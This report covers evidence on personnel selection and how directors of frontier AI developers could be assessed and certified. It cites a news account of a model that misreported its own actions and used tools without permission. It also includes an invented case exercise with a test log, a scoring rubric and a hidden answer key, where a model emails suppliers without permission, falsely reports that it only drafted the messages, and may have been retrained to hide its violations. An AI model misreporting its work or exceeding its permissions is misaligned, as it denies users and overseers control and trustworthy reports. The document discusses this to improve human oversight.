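*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the main meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many earlier studies) of selection methods. It estimated each method's predictive validity, mostly by comparing scores with supervisors' ratings. The table compares these estimates with those in an influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter.

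| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end, 2022 | Chance that the higher scorer of two does the job better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 59% |
| Situational judgment test | None | 0.26 | 0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
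| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. An assessment centre is a set of exercises, such as role-plays and group discussions, that trained assessors observe. In a situational judgment test, candidates read about a difficult situation and choose a response.

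A method's validity would fall below the low end in about one setting in ten. The last column converts the 2022 estimates into the chance of picking the better of two random candidates, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%, and even the best method picks the worse candidate about a third of the time.

Years of experience predict job performance hardly better than a coin toss. This weakens the case for qualifications that require three or five years in a field, although a minimum requirement may still exclude people who have never done the work. Job-knowledge tests written for the job in question had an average validity of 0.31 before any corrections, compared with 0.22 for job-knowledge tests of all kinds. By analogy, an exam on reading a frontier model's risk report should predict a director's performance better than a general AI exam would.

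### The corrections and the dispute over them

Researchers don't observe these figures directly. They observe weaker correlations and correct them, for two reasons.

Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which makes any test seem to predict job performance less well than it does. To correct for this, Sackett and colleagues usually assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60 and divided the correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of 0.60. For job-specific knowledge tests, this raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.40 (0.31 ÷ √0.60).

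The other correction is for range restriction. If a company hires only people who did well in an interview, it can later observe only people with good interview scores, and the correlation among them will be weaker than among all the applicants. Earlier researchers made large corrections for this. For structured interviews, one meta-analysis raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.37 by correcting for unreliable ratings, then to 0.51 by correcting for range restriction. But the data for the range restriction correction came from only 14 of 245 studies.

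Sackett and colleagues argued that such studies were unusual. In about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees whom the company had hired in some other way, so the range of scores was probably not much narrower than among applicants. Sackett and colleagues therefore corrected for range restriction only when they had a sound basis for doing so, which is the main reason most of their estimates are lower.

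Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that studies of existing employees often do show a restricted range, because companies sometimes test people with the same method they used to hire them, and because weak employees leave and strong ones get promoted. Ones and Viswesvaran also rejected caution as a reason not to correct for this, because "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

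Much of the argument concerns one large set of American cognitive ability tests. The older analysis of those tests estimated that scores varied about 50% more among applicants than among employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, applied much the same method to newer data and got 6%. They favour correcting for this difference whenever the necessary data exist. Their case looks stronger to an outsider, at least for studies with no information on how the company originally hired people. A nominating committee doesn't have to settle this, because structured interviews clearly outperform unstructured ones in both the 1998 and the 2022 figures.

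### Why a board is different

Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply to supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and directors have no supervisor. Other directors could provide the ratings, but they may give poor ones to a director who rightly delays a profitable release.

Raters also agree less about complicated jobs. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues cite an average reliability of 0.46 for ratings of managers and 0.61 for other staff. They therefore raised their validity estimate for assessment centres, which employers mostly use for managers, from 0.29 to 0.33. Ratings of directors could easily be even less reliable.

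Candidates for a board seat are also more alike than applicants for most jobs, because a committee interviews only a few people with distinguished careers. If their interview scores varied half as much as those of ordinary applicants, a validity of 0.42 would fall to about 0.23, and the chance of picking the better of two candidates would fall from 64% to 57%.

Still, methods that sample the job itself mostly did better than tests of general traits, and there's no obvious reason to expect the opposite for directors.

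A structured interview is the cheapest method to start with. Each candidate could answer the same question: "Tell me about a time when you opposed a decision that most of your colleagues supported. What did you know, what did you do, and what happened next?" Every interviewer would ask the same follow-up questions, including what the strongest opposing argument was. A candidate who complained afterwards might score low, while one who raised a specific objection before the decision and proposed something the others could do about it might score high. The committee could then ask a former colleague about the same event.

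### A case exercise based on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model could complete harder tasks without help than earlier models could. But it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at waiting for the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools without permission even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

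This case suits an exercise because the model's strengths made it tempting to release, and the problem was not simply a lack of ability. But many candidates will know how it ended and assume that the right answer is to cancel, so the exercise below borrows only the two problems and the planned release in a chatbot and a coding tool. **The company, people, numbers, dates and events are invented.** The two tests are realistic, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the predecessor's safety report, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

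The candidate plays a member of the risk committee at a developer called Larkfield. It is 20 September, and the company wants to release its new model in nine days. The candidate reads for 40 minutes, spends 25 minutes in a meeting with actors who play the chair, the chief executive and the head of testing, then takes 15 minutes to write down a decision. There are five briefing papers:

- **The chief executive's recommendation.** The model finishes far more long tasks unaided than its predecessor and "meets both of our alignment limits".
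- **A test summary.** The model gave a false account of its own actions in 3% of tests (the limit is 4%) and went beyond the user's permission in 2% (the limit is 3%).
- **The test log**, shown below.
- **A note from the head of sales.** Each week of delay would cost $15 million, and the largest customer wants a launch date.
- **An objection from a researcher.** If users give the model a million tasks a day, a 2% rate means that it will exceed its permission 20,000 times a day.

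| Date | Entry in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Honesty test | 12 false accounts in 400 (3%) |
| 5 September | Permission test | 24 violations in 400 (6%) |
| 8–15 September | Retraining to reduce violations | Completed |
| 17 September | Permission test | 8 violations in 400 (2%) |

The omitted fact is that nobody repeated the honesty test after the retraining. The 3% in the summary comes from the earlier version of the model, which the company no longer plans to release. Retraining a model to avoid violations might also teach it to hide them, so the company can't rely on the old score. Candidates can discover the missing test by comparing dates, without any research experience. The researcher's objection is correct and worth discussing, but it draws attention away from the missing test.

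An especially careful candidate might also question the permission result. With 8 violations in 400 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 4%, so the model may exceed the 3% limit.

The actors follow a script. When the candidate first asks about honesty, the chief executive replies that the team has run hundreds of tests on this model. If the candidate asks again, the chief executive offers to repeat any test after the launch. Only by asking a third time, or by asking the head of testing directly, does the candidate learn that nobody has repeated the test and that doing so would take six days. The company could therefore repeat it before the planned launch, but a candidate who assumes the company must choose between safety and the schedule will miss this.

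Fifteen minutes into the meeting, the chair reads out a message. Half the candidates, chosen at random, hear that a customer with early access to the retrained model has complained that it emailed 60 suppliers without permission and then reported that it had only drafted the messages. The other half hear that an outside laboratory has run the honesty test on the retrained model and found 6 false accounts in 400 (1.5%).

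A good candidate should become more cautious after the first message and less cautious after the second. Using both versions helps the certifier see whether assessors are rewarding judgment or just caution.

Assessors score four behaviours from 1 to 5, with 2 and 4 for performances between the levels described:

| Behaviour | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the gap (before the message) | Accepts that the model meets both limits | Asks whether the tests were thorough | Asks whether anyone repeated the honesty test after retraining, and explains why it matters |
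| Pressing for an answer | Drops a question after one evasive reply | Asks again, then accepts a promise to look into it later | Keeps asking, politely, until someone gives a clear answer |
| Responding to the message | Ignores it | Changes position in a sensible direction but can't explain how far | Says what the message does and doesn't show, and adjusts the decision to fit |
| Deciding | Asks for "more assurance" and decides nothing | Decides, but sets conditions that nobody could check | Decides, and names a condition, a person responsible, a deadline and a result that would change the decision |

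Candidates can score 5 for deciding whether to approve, delay or refuse the release. A certifier with an openly precautionary standard could also mark which option they choose.

Nobody has tried this exercise. It is a kind of work sample, so the validity of 0.33 in the first table is the closest guide to how well it might predict performance. But one meeting about one model is a small sample of a director's work. Sackett and colleagues calculated that combining six common selection methods could reach a validity of 0.61, well above any single method. A certifier would therefore do better to use two or three different cases and a structured interview than one very elaborate case.

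### Comparing two assessors

Two assessors watch each candidate and score separately before they talk to each other. Suppose that six candidates receive these totals out of 20:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Second assessor | 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.75, which suggests that the assessors mostly agree about who did better. Averaging their scores would be more reliable than using either alone, with an estimated reliability of 0.86. But with only six candidates, the true correlation could be anything from about zero to 0.97, so a certifier would need scores from dozens of people before relying on the estimate.

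The correlation also doesn't show that the second assessor is harsher, by two points on average. This doesn't matter much if the same pair assesses everyone, but if different pairs assess different candidates, some people will fail because they got a harsher pair.

Candidate D's results show why the assessors should also compare their scores for each behaviour. With a pass mark of 12, D passes with the first assessor (4, 4, 3 and 3) and fails with the second (4, 1, 2 and 2). The assessors differ most on pressing for an answer. When they compare notes, they find that D dropped the question in the meeting but then demanded the missing test in the written decision. The first assessor gave credit for the written demand and the second didn't.

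Both had a point, so the certifier should clarify what the scale measures. If it is meant to measure how people behave in front of a chief executive, only what D said in the meeting should count. The assessors can then watch the recording again and rescore that behaviour. They should keep their original scores on file, because scores agreed after a discussion would exaggerate the method's consistency.

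### Tabletop simulations

In a tabletop simulation, a group plays out a crisis over several hours while a facilitator describes the consequences of each decision. Most simulations are designed for teaching or exploring possible futures, not for assessing individuals.

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, players act as governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. It is meant to let decision-makers experience how a race can develop and how hard agreements are to keep. In 2024 its facilitators published lessons from 43 games, describing patterns in what groups did, such as how often a race made the situation less stable. They didn't track which players later made better decisions in their jobs.

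The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a similar exercise while writing its scenario AI 2027. Some players represent governments or the head of a leading developer, and someone plays the AI systems. This can help writers notice reactions they hadn't thought of. A director might learn from the exercise how little time a board could have in a crisis, but playing a president well is weak evidence that someone can question a risk report.

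Boards are more likely to have taken part in a cybersecurity exercise. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers Exercise in a Box, a free tool for practising the response to an attack. Such exercises are mainly for finding gaps in a company's plans, such as nobody knowing who is allowed to shut down a system at the weekend. A frontier developer's board could use the same format to rehearse the theft of a model, and would probably learn something useful even if nobody received a score.

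There appears to be no published evidence that performance in any of these simulations predicts how well a person oversees risk. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a player's success depends on the rest of the group and on the facilitator's beliefs about AI. If the facilitator thinks advanced systems will probably escape human control, cautious players will tend to look wise; otherwise, they will seem to have wasted an opportunity.

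A certifier could make a simulation more suitable for assessment by having one candidate play the director and actors play the other roles, with the same sequence of events each time. This would resemble an assessment-centre exercise, for which there is at least some evidence from ordinary management jobs.

### Coaching, acting and leaked cases

People can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through practice. Sackett and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an employer can tell unsuccessful candidates what to work on. A candidate who learns to compare the dates in a test log will be a better director. Practice is a problem only if candidates learn to look competent without becoming so, for example by regularly saying "I'm not comfortable with this".

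The certifier can give every candidate a practice case and the rating scale, so that expensive coaching is less of an advantage. It can also vary what is missing from each case, and include some cases in which nothing important is missing. Candidates who object out of habit would then lose marks for delaying a sound proposal.

It is harder to stop candidates from putting on a performance for the assessor. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance over a long period. They illustrate maximum performance with a US Army study in which soldiers did tasks such as repairing a radio while an observer filled in a checklist. Most people make an effort for an hour when someone is watching. The case exercise can therefore show that a candidate is able to contradict a chief executive, but not that they will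 still do it in their third year on the board, when the chief executive is a friend and nobody is assessing them. Structured interviews about past decisions, checked with people who were there, are better evidence of that.

Assessors may also favour candidates who share their views on AI risk. Describing the behaviours at each level and comparing scores across the two versions of the message both reduce this bias. In an older meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite, assessment centres predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when all came from one group. For directors, a sensible team might be an experienced director, someone who has run model evaluations, and a psychologist.

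In group exercises, one forceful participant can leave everyone else with nothing to say, and a timid candidate can look perceptive by agreeing with someone who found the flaw. Using scripted actors as the other participants avoids most of these problems. If the certifier wants to see how candidates work with other directors, it can have each candidate write down a decision before the discussion, then put each of them in a second group with different people.

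Leaks are likely because the candidates come from a small field and many know one another. A candidate who has heard about the missing honesty test could spot the omission in a minute. The certifier could write several versions of each case, retire them after a few uses, and watch for scores that rise over time. But it would need many people to attempt each version to know whether the versions are equally difficult, and there may be only a few dozen candidates a year. It could ask managers from other industries to try new versions first, although they might find different parts of the case difficult than the candidates would.

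## How would anyone know whether a credential works?

A certifier could run the Larkfield exercise perfectly and still not know whether the people who pass it make better directors. Test developers have an established procedure for finding out, and most of it would work for directors of frontier AI developers. The last step, comparing scores with later performance, would be very hard.

The procedure comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint guide by three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). In *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, Cizek, Schmid and colleagues (2016) turned the guide's 2014 edition and other guidelines into a checklist for certifiers. They warn that a program can tick every item and still be poor. For example, it can satisfy an item by reporting that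 its exam is unreliable.

### From the job to the exam

A certifier first has to write down what a pass means. It might mean that the holder can find the weak points in a risk report and defend a decision about it. It shouldn't mean that the holder's company is safe, because no exam could show that.

The next step is to analyse the role. According to *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), certifiers often send practitioners a list of tasks and ask how often they do each one and how important it is. This is efficient, but it tends to miss the thinking that connects the tasks. It could also mislead for directors, because refusing a release would rank near the bottom for frequency.

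Some professions use a grid instead, with situations down the side and competencies across the top. For directors, the situations could include a proposed release, the theft of a model and a request to raise the company's risk limit. The competencies would be technical understanding, risk management, judgment and independent challenge. The certifier decides how many marks to give each cell, and the completed grid is the test plan.

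Experts write questions to fit the plan, other experts check them, and the certifier tries them out on people like the intended candidates. A question that strong candidates get wrong as often as weak ones is probably flawed. Detecting this takes a lot of answers, and Margolis and colleagues point out that programs with fewer than 50 candidates a year struggle at this stage. A credential for directors of frontier developers would almost certainly be that small.

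### Setting the pass mark

Certifiers most often use a version of the Angoff method. Each member of an expert panel imagines a group of candidates who are only just competent, and estimates what share of them would answer each question correctly. The sum of a member's estimates is the score that such a candidate should get, and the panel's average becomes the pass mark. Here is an invented example with five questions:

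| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a score below the danger threshold show? | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Which test did nobody repeat after the retraining? | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Who should check the work of a risk's owner? | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Why might a model mention that it is in a test? | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Do 8 violations in 400 tests prove a rate below 3%? | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
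| **Expected score out of 5** | **3.4** | **3.1** | **3.1** | **3.2** |

The pass mark is 3.2 out of 5, or 32 in a 50-question exam of the same difficulty.

Imagining the candidates is harder than doing the arithmetic. Margolis and colleagues explain that experts who qualified long ago may expect too much of a newcomer, while others underestimate how hard candidates prepare. A panel for company directors would have a more basic problem, because nobody has agreed what a just-competent director can do. The certifier could ask a second panel to repeat the work. If the two pass marks were far apart, candidates could reasonably regard either one as mostly opinion.

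For a case exercise, the panel could watch recordings and judge which performances were good enough. The certifier would then choose the passing score that best separates those performances from the rest.

According to the Standards, certifiers shouldn't lower the pass mark to make up for a shortage of qualified people. Margolis and colleagues cite a 1989 finding that licensing bodies often did so anyway. A frontier developer with an empty board seat and one willing candidate would be very tempted to ask for a lower pass mark.

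The Standards also put particular weight on consistent pass-or-fail decisions. If scores on two versions of an exam correlated at 0.8 and half the candidates passed each version, about one candidate in five would pass one version and fail the other. Even at 0.9, about one in seven would. Retakes add to the errors, because a candidate who isn't competent but has a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 27% chance of passing within three.

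### What success looks like

The best example of a credential that predicts something important comes from medicine. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of hospital patients. They linked the doctors' scores on the internal medicine certification exam to the outcomes of 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65.

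Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference comes to about one death for every 360 patients. After 30 days the gap in deaths had narrowed to 3.5%, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

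Gray and colleagues adjusted for differences between hospitals and patients, so the result isn't just due to high scorers working in better hospitals. But high scorers may differ in other ways, such as being more conscientious. The exam could still help a hospital choose doctors, but the result doesn't show that studying more for it would save lives.

At the end of training, supervisors had rated the same doctors on overall competence and knowledge, and neither rating predicted any of the outcomes. In a separate study, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings*, ratings of professionalism and communication did predict what patients later said about their doctors. So supervisors may be better at judging how doctors treat people than at judging their medical ability. A certifier who used a board chair's ratings to check its exam might similarly learn which directors are pleasant to work with rather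 than which are competent in AI safety.

The link between doctors' exam performance and patient outcomes is less direct than the "straight line" described in the American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). The board runs the exam and employs at least two of the researchers. Still, no AI or director credential discussed so far has comparable evidence behind it.

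### Compulsory licences

The physician study was possible partly because doctors with low scores still treated patients. When people who fail an exam never get a licence, nobody can find out how they would have performed. Doctors in the US can practise without specialist certification, so researchers can compare those who have it with those who don't. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which certified internists were five times less likely to face disciplinary action. Here too, the certified doctors may have been more careful to begin with.

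Economists study licences by comparing places or periods with stricter and looser rules. A 2015 White House review of this research concluded that most studies had not found that licensing improved quality or safety, though it tended to raise prices. But licensing midwives in the early twentieth-century United States appears to have reduced maternal deaths, at a time when many midwives had little formal training.

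If those findings carry over, a compulsory licence for directors would help most when some current directors lack basic knowledge that a course can teach, and less when the main weakness is giving in to the chief executive. Either way, it would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

### Boards with AI expertise

Researchers at MIT have compared companies whose boards know about new technology with companies whose boards don't. According to Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*, they used software to search directors' biographies for words that suggest such knowledge. In 2019 they searched for 275 words and phrases, and called a board digitally savvy if at least three directors qualified. About a quarter of large US companies had such a board, and those companies did roughly 30% better than others on several financial measures. Companies with only one or two qualifying directors did no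 better than the rest.

By 2024, 72% of boards met the old definition, and meeting it no longer had a statistically significant link with performance. The researchers then drew up a new list of 162 words, with more about AI, and applied it to 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies. This time 26% of boards qualified. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) was 10.9 percentage points above the industry average, while that of the other companies was 3.8 points below it.

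The second figure adds almost nothing to the first, because if a quarter of companies are 10.9 points above the average, the rest must be about 3.8 points below it.

*AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, makes a causal claim in its title that a correlation can't support. The biographies and the financial results both cover 2021 to early 2024, so successful companies may have found it easier to recruit people with AI on their CVs. The researchers also chose the new words after the old ones had stopped predicting performance. It would be fairer to test whether the 2024 list predicts results from 2025 onwards.

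A keyword in a biography is also a crude proxy, because the same keyword could describe a director who has run model evaluations and one who approved a customer service chatbot. Estimates of how common expertise is therefore depend on how researchers define it. Business Chief (2026) cites a finding by The Conference Board, a business research group, that only 2.7% of directors on the S&P 500 boards that call AI a material risk had disclosed AI expertise. By contrast, at least 7.5% of all directors on the MIT boards must have qualified for a quarter of those boards to have three qualifying directors each.

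Even if expertise could be measured perfectly, return on equity would not measure safety. A board that approved a dangerous model early might report high returns that year.

Comparing certified directors with uncertified ones wouldn't be much better, since people who volunteer for an exam probably differ from those who don't. India allows a better comparison because, since 2019, it has required many independent directors to pass an online test but exempted those with enough experience. A researcher could compare directors just above and just below the experience cutoff, who should otherwise be fairly similar.

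### Too few directors and too few disasters

Suppose that a certifier had a good exam and, somehow, a good measure of how well each director oversees risk. It would still need enough directors to tell a real correlation from luck. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly:

n = (2.8 ÷ artanh r)² + 3

For a correlation of 0.2, that comes to 194 people. The next table shows the weakest correlation that a study of a given size would have an 80% chance of detecting.

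| People in the study | Weakest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 (one board) | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 120 (every director at 12 developers with ten each) | 0.25 |
| 194 | 0.20 |
| 6,898 (as many as in the physician study) | 0.03 |

A study of one board could detect a correlation only if it were far stronger than that of any selection method in ordinary jobs. Even a study of every director at all 12 developers would have only a 59% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

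Using the exam to choose directors would make this worse by narrowing the range of scores among directors. If only the better-scoring half of candidates became directors, a correlation of 0.2 among all candidates would fall to about 0.12 among those who served. The certifier would then need around 520 directors to detect it, several times as many as exist.

A credential could be useful long before anyone could prove it. If an exam's validity were 0.4, about as good as a structured interview in ordinary jobs, the share of above-median performers among people with above-median scores would be:

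½ + arcsin(0.4) ÷ π ≈ 63%

If directors were chosen at random, 50% would be above the median on average, or five on a board of ten. Choosing by credential would raise that to between six and seven. This is a worthwhile improvement, but nobody could distinguish it from chance by watching one board.

All of this assumes that good oversight can be measured, and nobody has agreed how to do that for catastrophic risk. Disasters are too rare to judge oversight by how many occur. Counting delayed releases would reward caution whether or not it was justified, and counting approvals would reward letting releases go ahead whether or not they were safe.

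### Planted errors

A certifier could instead measure something that happens more often, most practically the share of planted errors that a director finds in a risk report. An examiner takes a report, inserts ten known faults, such as a test result from the wrong version of the model, and includes some sections with no faults. The score counts both the faults that the director finds and the false alarms. The examiner should use archived or invented reports, because planting errors in one that a board was about to act on would be reckless.

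An examiner can learn little about one director from a single report. The examiner would need about 95 planted errors per director to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a director who finds 60% of errors from one who finds 40%. That is too many for a single sitting but feasible over several years of short exercises.

Comparing groups is easier. The developers could offer a course first to half of their directors, chosen at random, and then give everyone the same reports. With 60 directors in each half, the certifier would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about half a standard deviation. That is a fairly large effect for a course, but a course that takes a week should have an effect that large.

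Other intermediate outcomes are closer to real board work. Independent assessors could read board minutes without knowing who holds the credential, and record which directors asked about evidence that later turned out to matter. They could also check whether the conditions directors attached to a release had deadlines and were met. Companies would probably resist showing outsiders their minutes, which often leave out who said what.

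A more serious limitation of planted errors is that examiners can plant only the kinds they already know about. A director could find all ten and still miss a new kind of failure that causes a disaster. Finding an error on paper also takes less courage than raising it with the chief executive. And if boards began to reward high scores, directors might become very good at finding errors in documents but never ask whether the company should build the model at all.

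The certifier should announce in advance what result would make it change or abandon the credential. For example, it could promise to withdraw the credential if the first 60 holders find no more planted errors than 60 comparable people who don't hold it. Without such a promise, a certifier that earns money from the exam could respond to any poor result by saying it needs more data.

### Renewal and withdrawal

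An exam about frontier AI goes out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluator METR, reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three years, the interval between ISC2's revisions of its main security exam. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. The tasks are mostly software work, so other abilities may be growing more slowly.

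Some questions age more slowly than this. For example, a risk's owner shouldn't be the only person who checks it, however capable models become. But a question that assumes a model can't work unaided for a whole day may be out of date by the next exam. The certifier could mark the questions that depend on what models can do and review them every six months, during which horizons would roughly triple.

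Credential holders' knowledge also goes out of date. Instead of an exam every ten years or so, several American medical boards now send doctors a few questions every month or two and give them the answers immediately afterwards. ABIM offers a version of this, and researchers compared the scores of more than 4,000 hospitalists with the outcomes of over 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top-scoring quarter were 8% less likely to die within a week, which Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, reports as 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays.

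Those stays took place in the two years before the doctors answered the questions, so the result suggests that the scores reflect good care, but not that answering the questions improved it.

Quarterly questions would suit directors, who already meet about that often. After another developer published a risk report, each credential holder could get three questions about it and a week to answer. If someone stopped answering, their credential would expire automatically. Expiry is much simpler than withdrawal because the certifier doesn't have to prove wrongdoing.

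A certifier would still need to withdraw the credential from people who cheat, lie in their application or hide a conflict of interest. Margolis and colleagues describe an American case in which a testing company cancelled the score of a would-be school principal who had refused to stop writing when time was up. The court sided with the company because the company had followed its own procedures, which suggests that a certifier should publish its rules before it has to enforce them.

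Withdrawing the credential for poor oversight would be harder, because the certifier would rarely see what happened in the boardroom. The certifier could at least require holders to report any regulator's finding against them, as actuaries with practising certificates must. It could also list withdrawn credentials on a public register.

### Exams when candidates have AI help

The 2014 edition of the Standards is older than modern chatbots, so it offers little help with candidates who use AI. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people named to revise it. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents asked for the new edition to cover AI.

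Like forecasting tests, multiple-choice exams now need supervision to stop candidates from copying a chatbot's answers. But a complete ban on AI would make the exam less like the job. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones* argues that language models can often give better-informed advice than overstretched part-time directors. If so, an exam without AI might fail a candidate who would do the job well with it.

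Professions that let candidates look things up during exams have dealt with a milder version of this problem. Accountants can consult the US tax code during parts of their exam, and some doctors can use an online medical reference during theirs. Margolis and colleagues think allowing references can work if the exam is timed and the questions require candidates to combine information. If a layperson with unlimited time could pass by looking up the answers, passing would not show competence.

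A director's exam could have two supervised parts. In the first, candidates would explain a short test report aloud without help, because directors need to follow a discussion in the room to be able to interrupt it. In the second, every candidate would get the same AI assistant, a long risk report and the assistant's summary of it. Candidates would have to notice that the summary leaves out something important.

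This would test a skill that people still seem to need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A director who asks an AI assistant whether the testers tried hard enough may get a fluent answer that shows little judgment. Assistants could improve within one or two renewal periods, so the certifier should regularly give the exam to an assistant working alone. If the assistant passes, the exam no longer shows what the director adds.

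The certifier would also have to choose which assistant to provide. If it used the newest model each time, the exam could be easier to pass in June than in January. If it kept an old one, candidates would soon be practising with a tool nobody uses. Some candidates will sit on the board of the company that made the assistant, so the exam should include at least one case where the assistant summarises its own developer's risk report.
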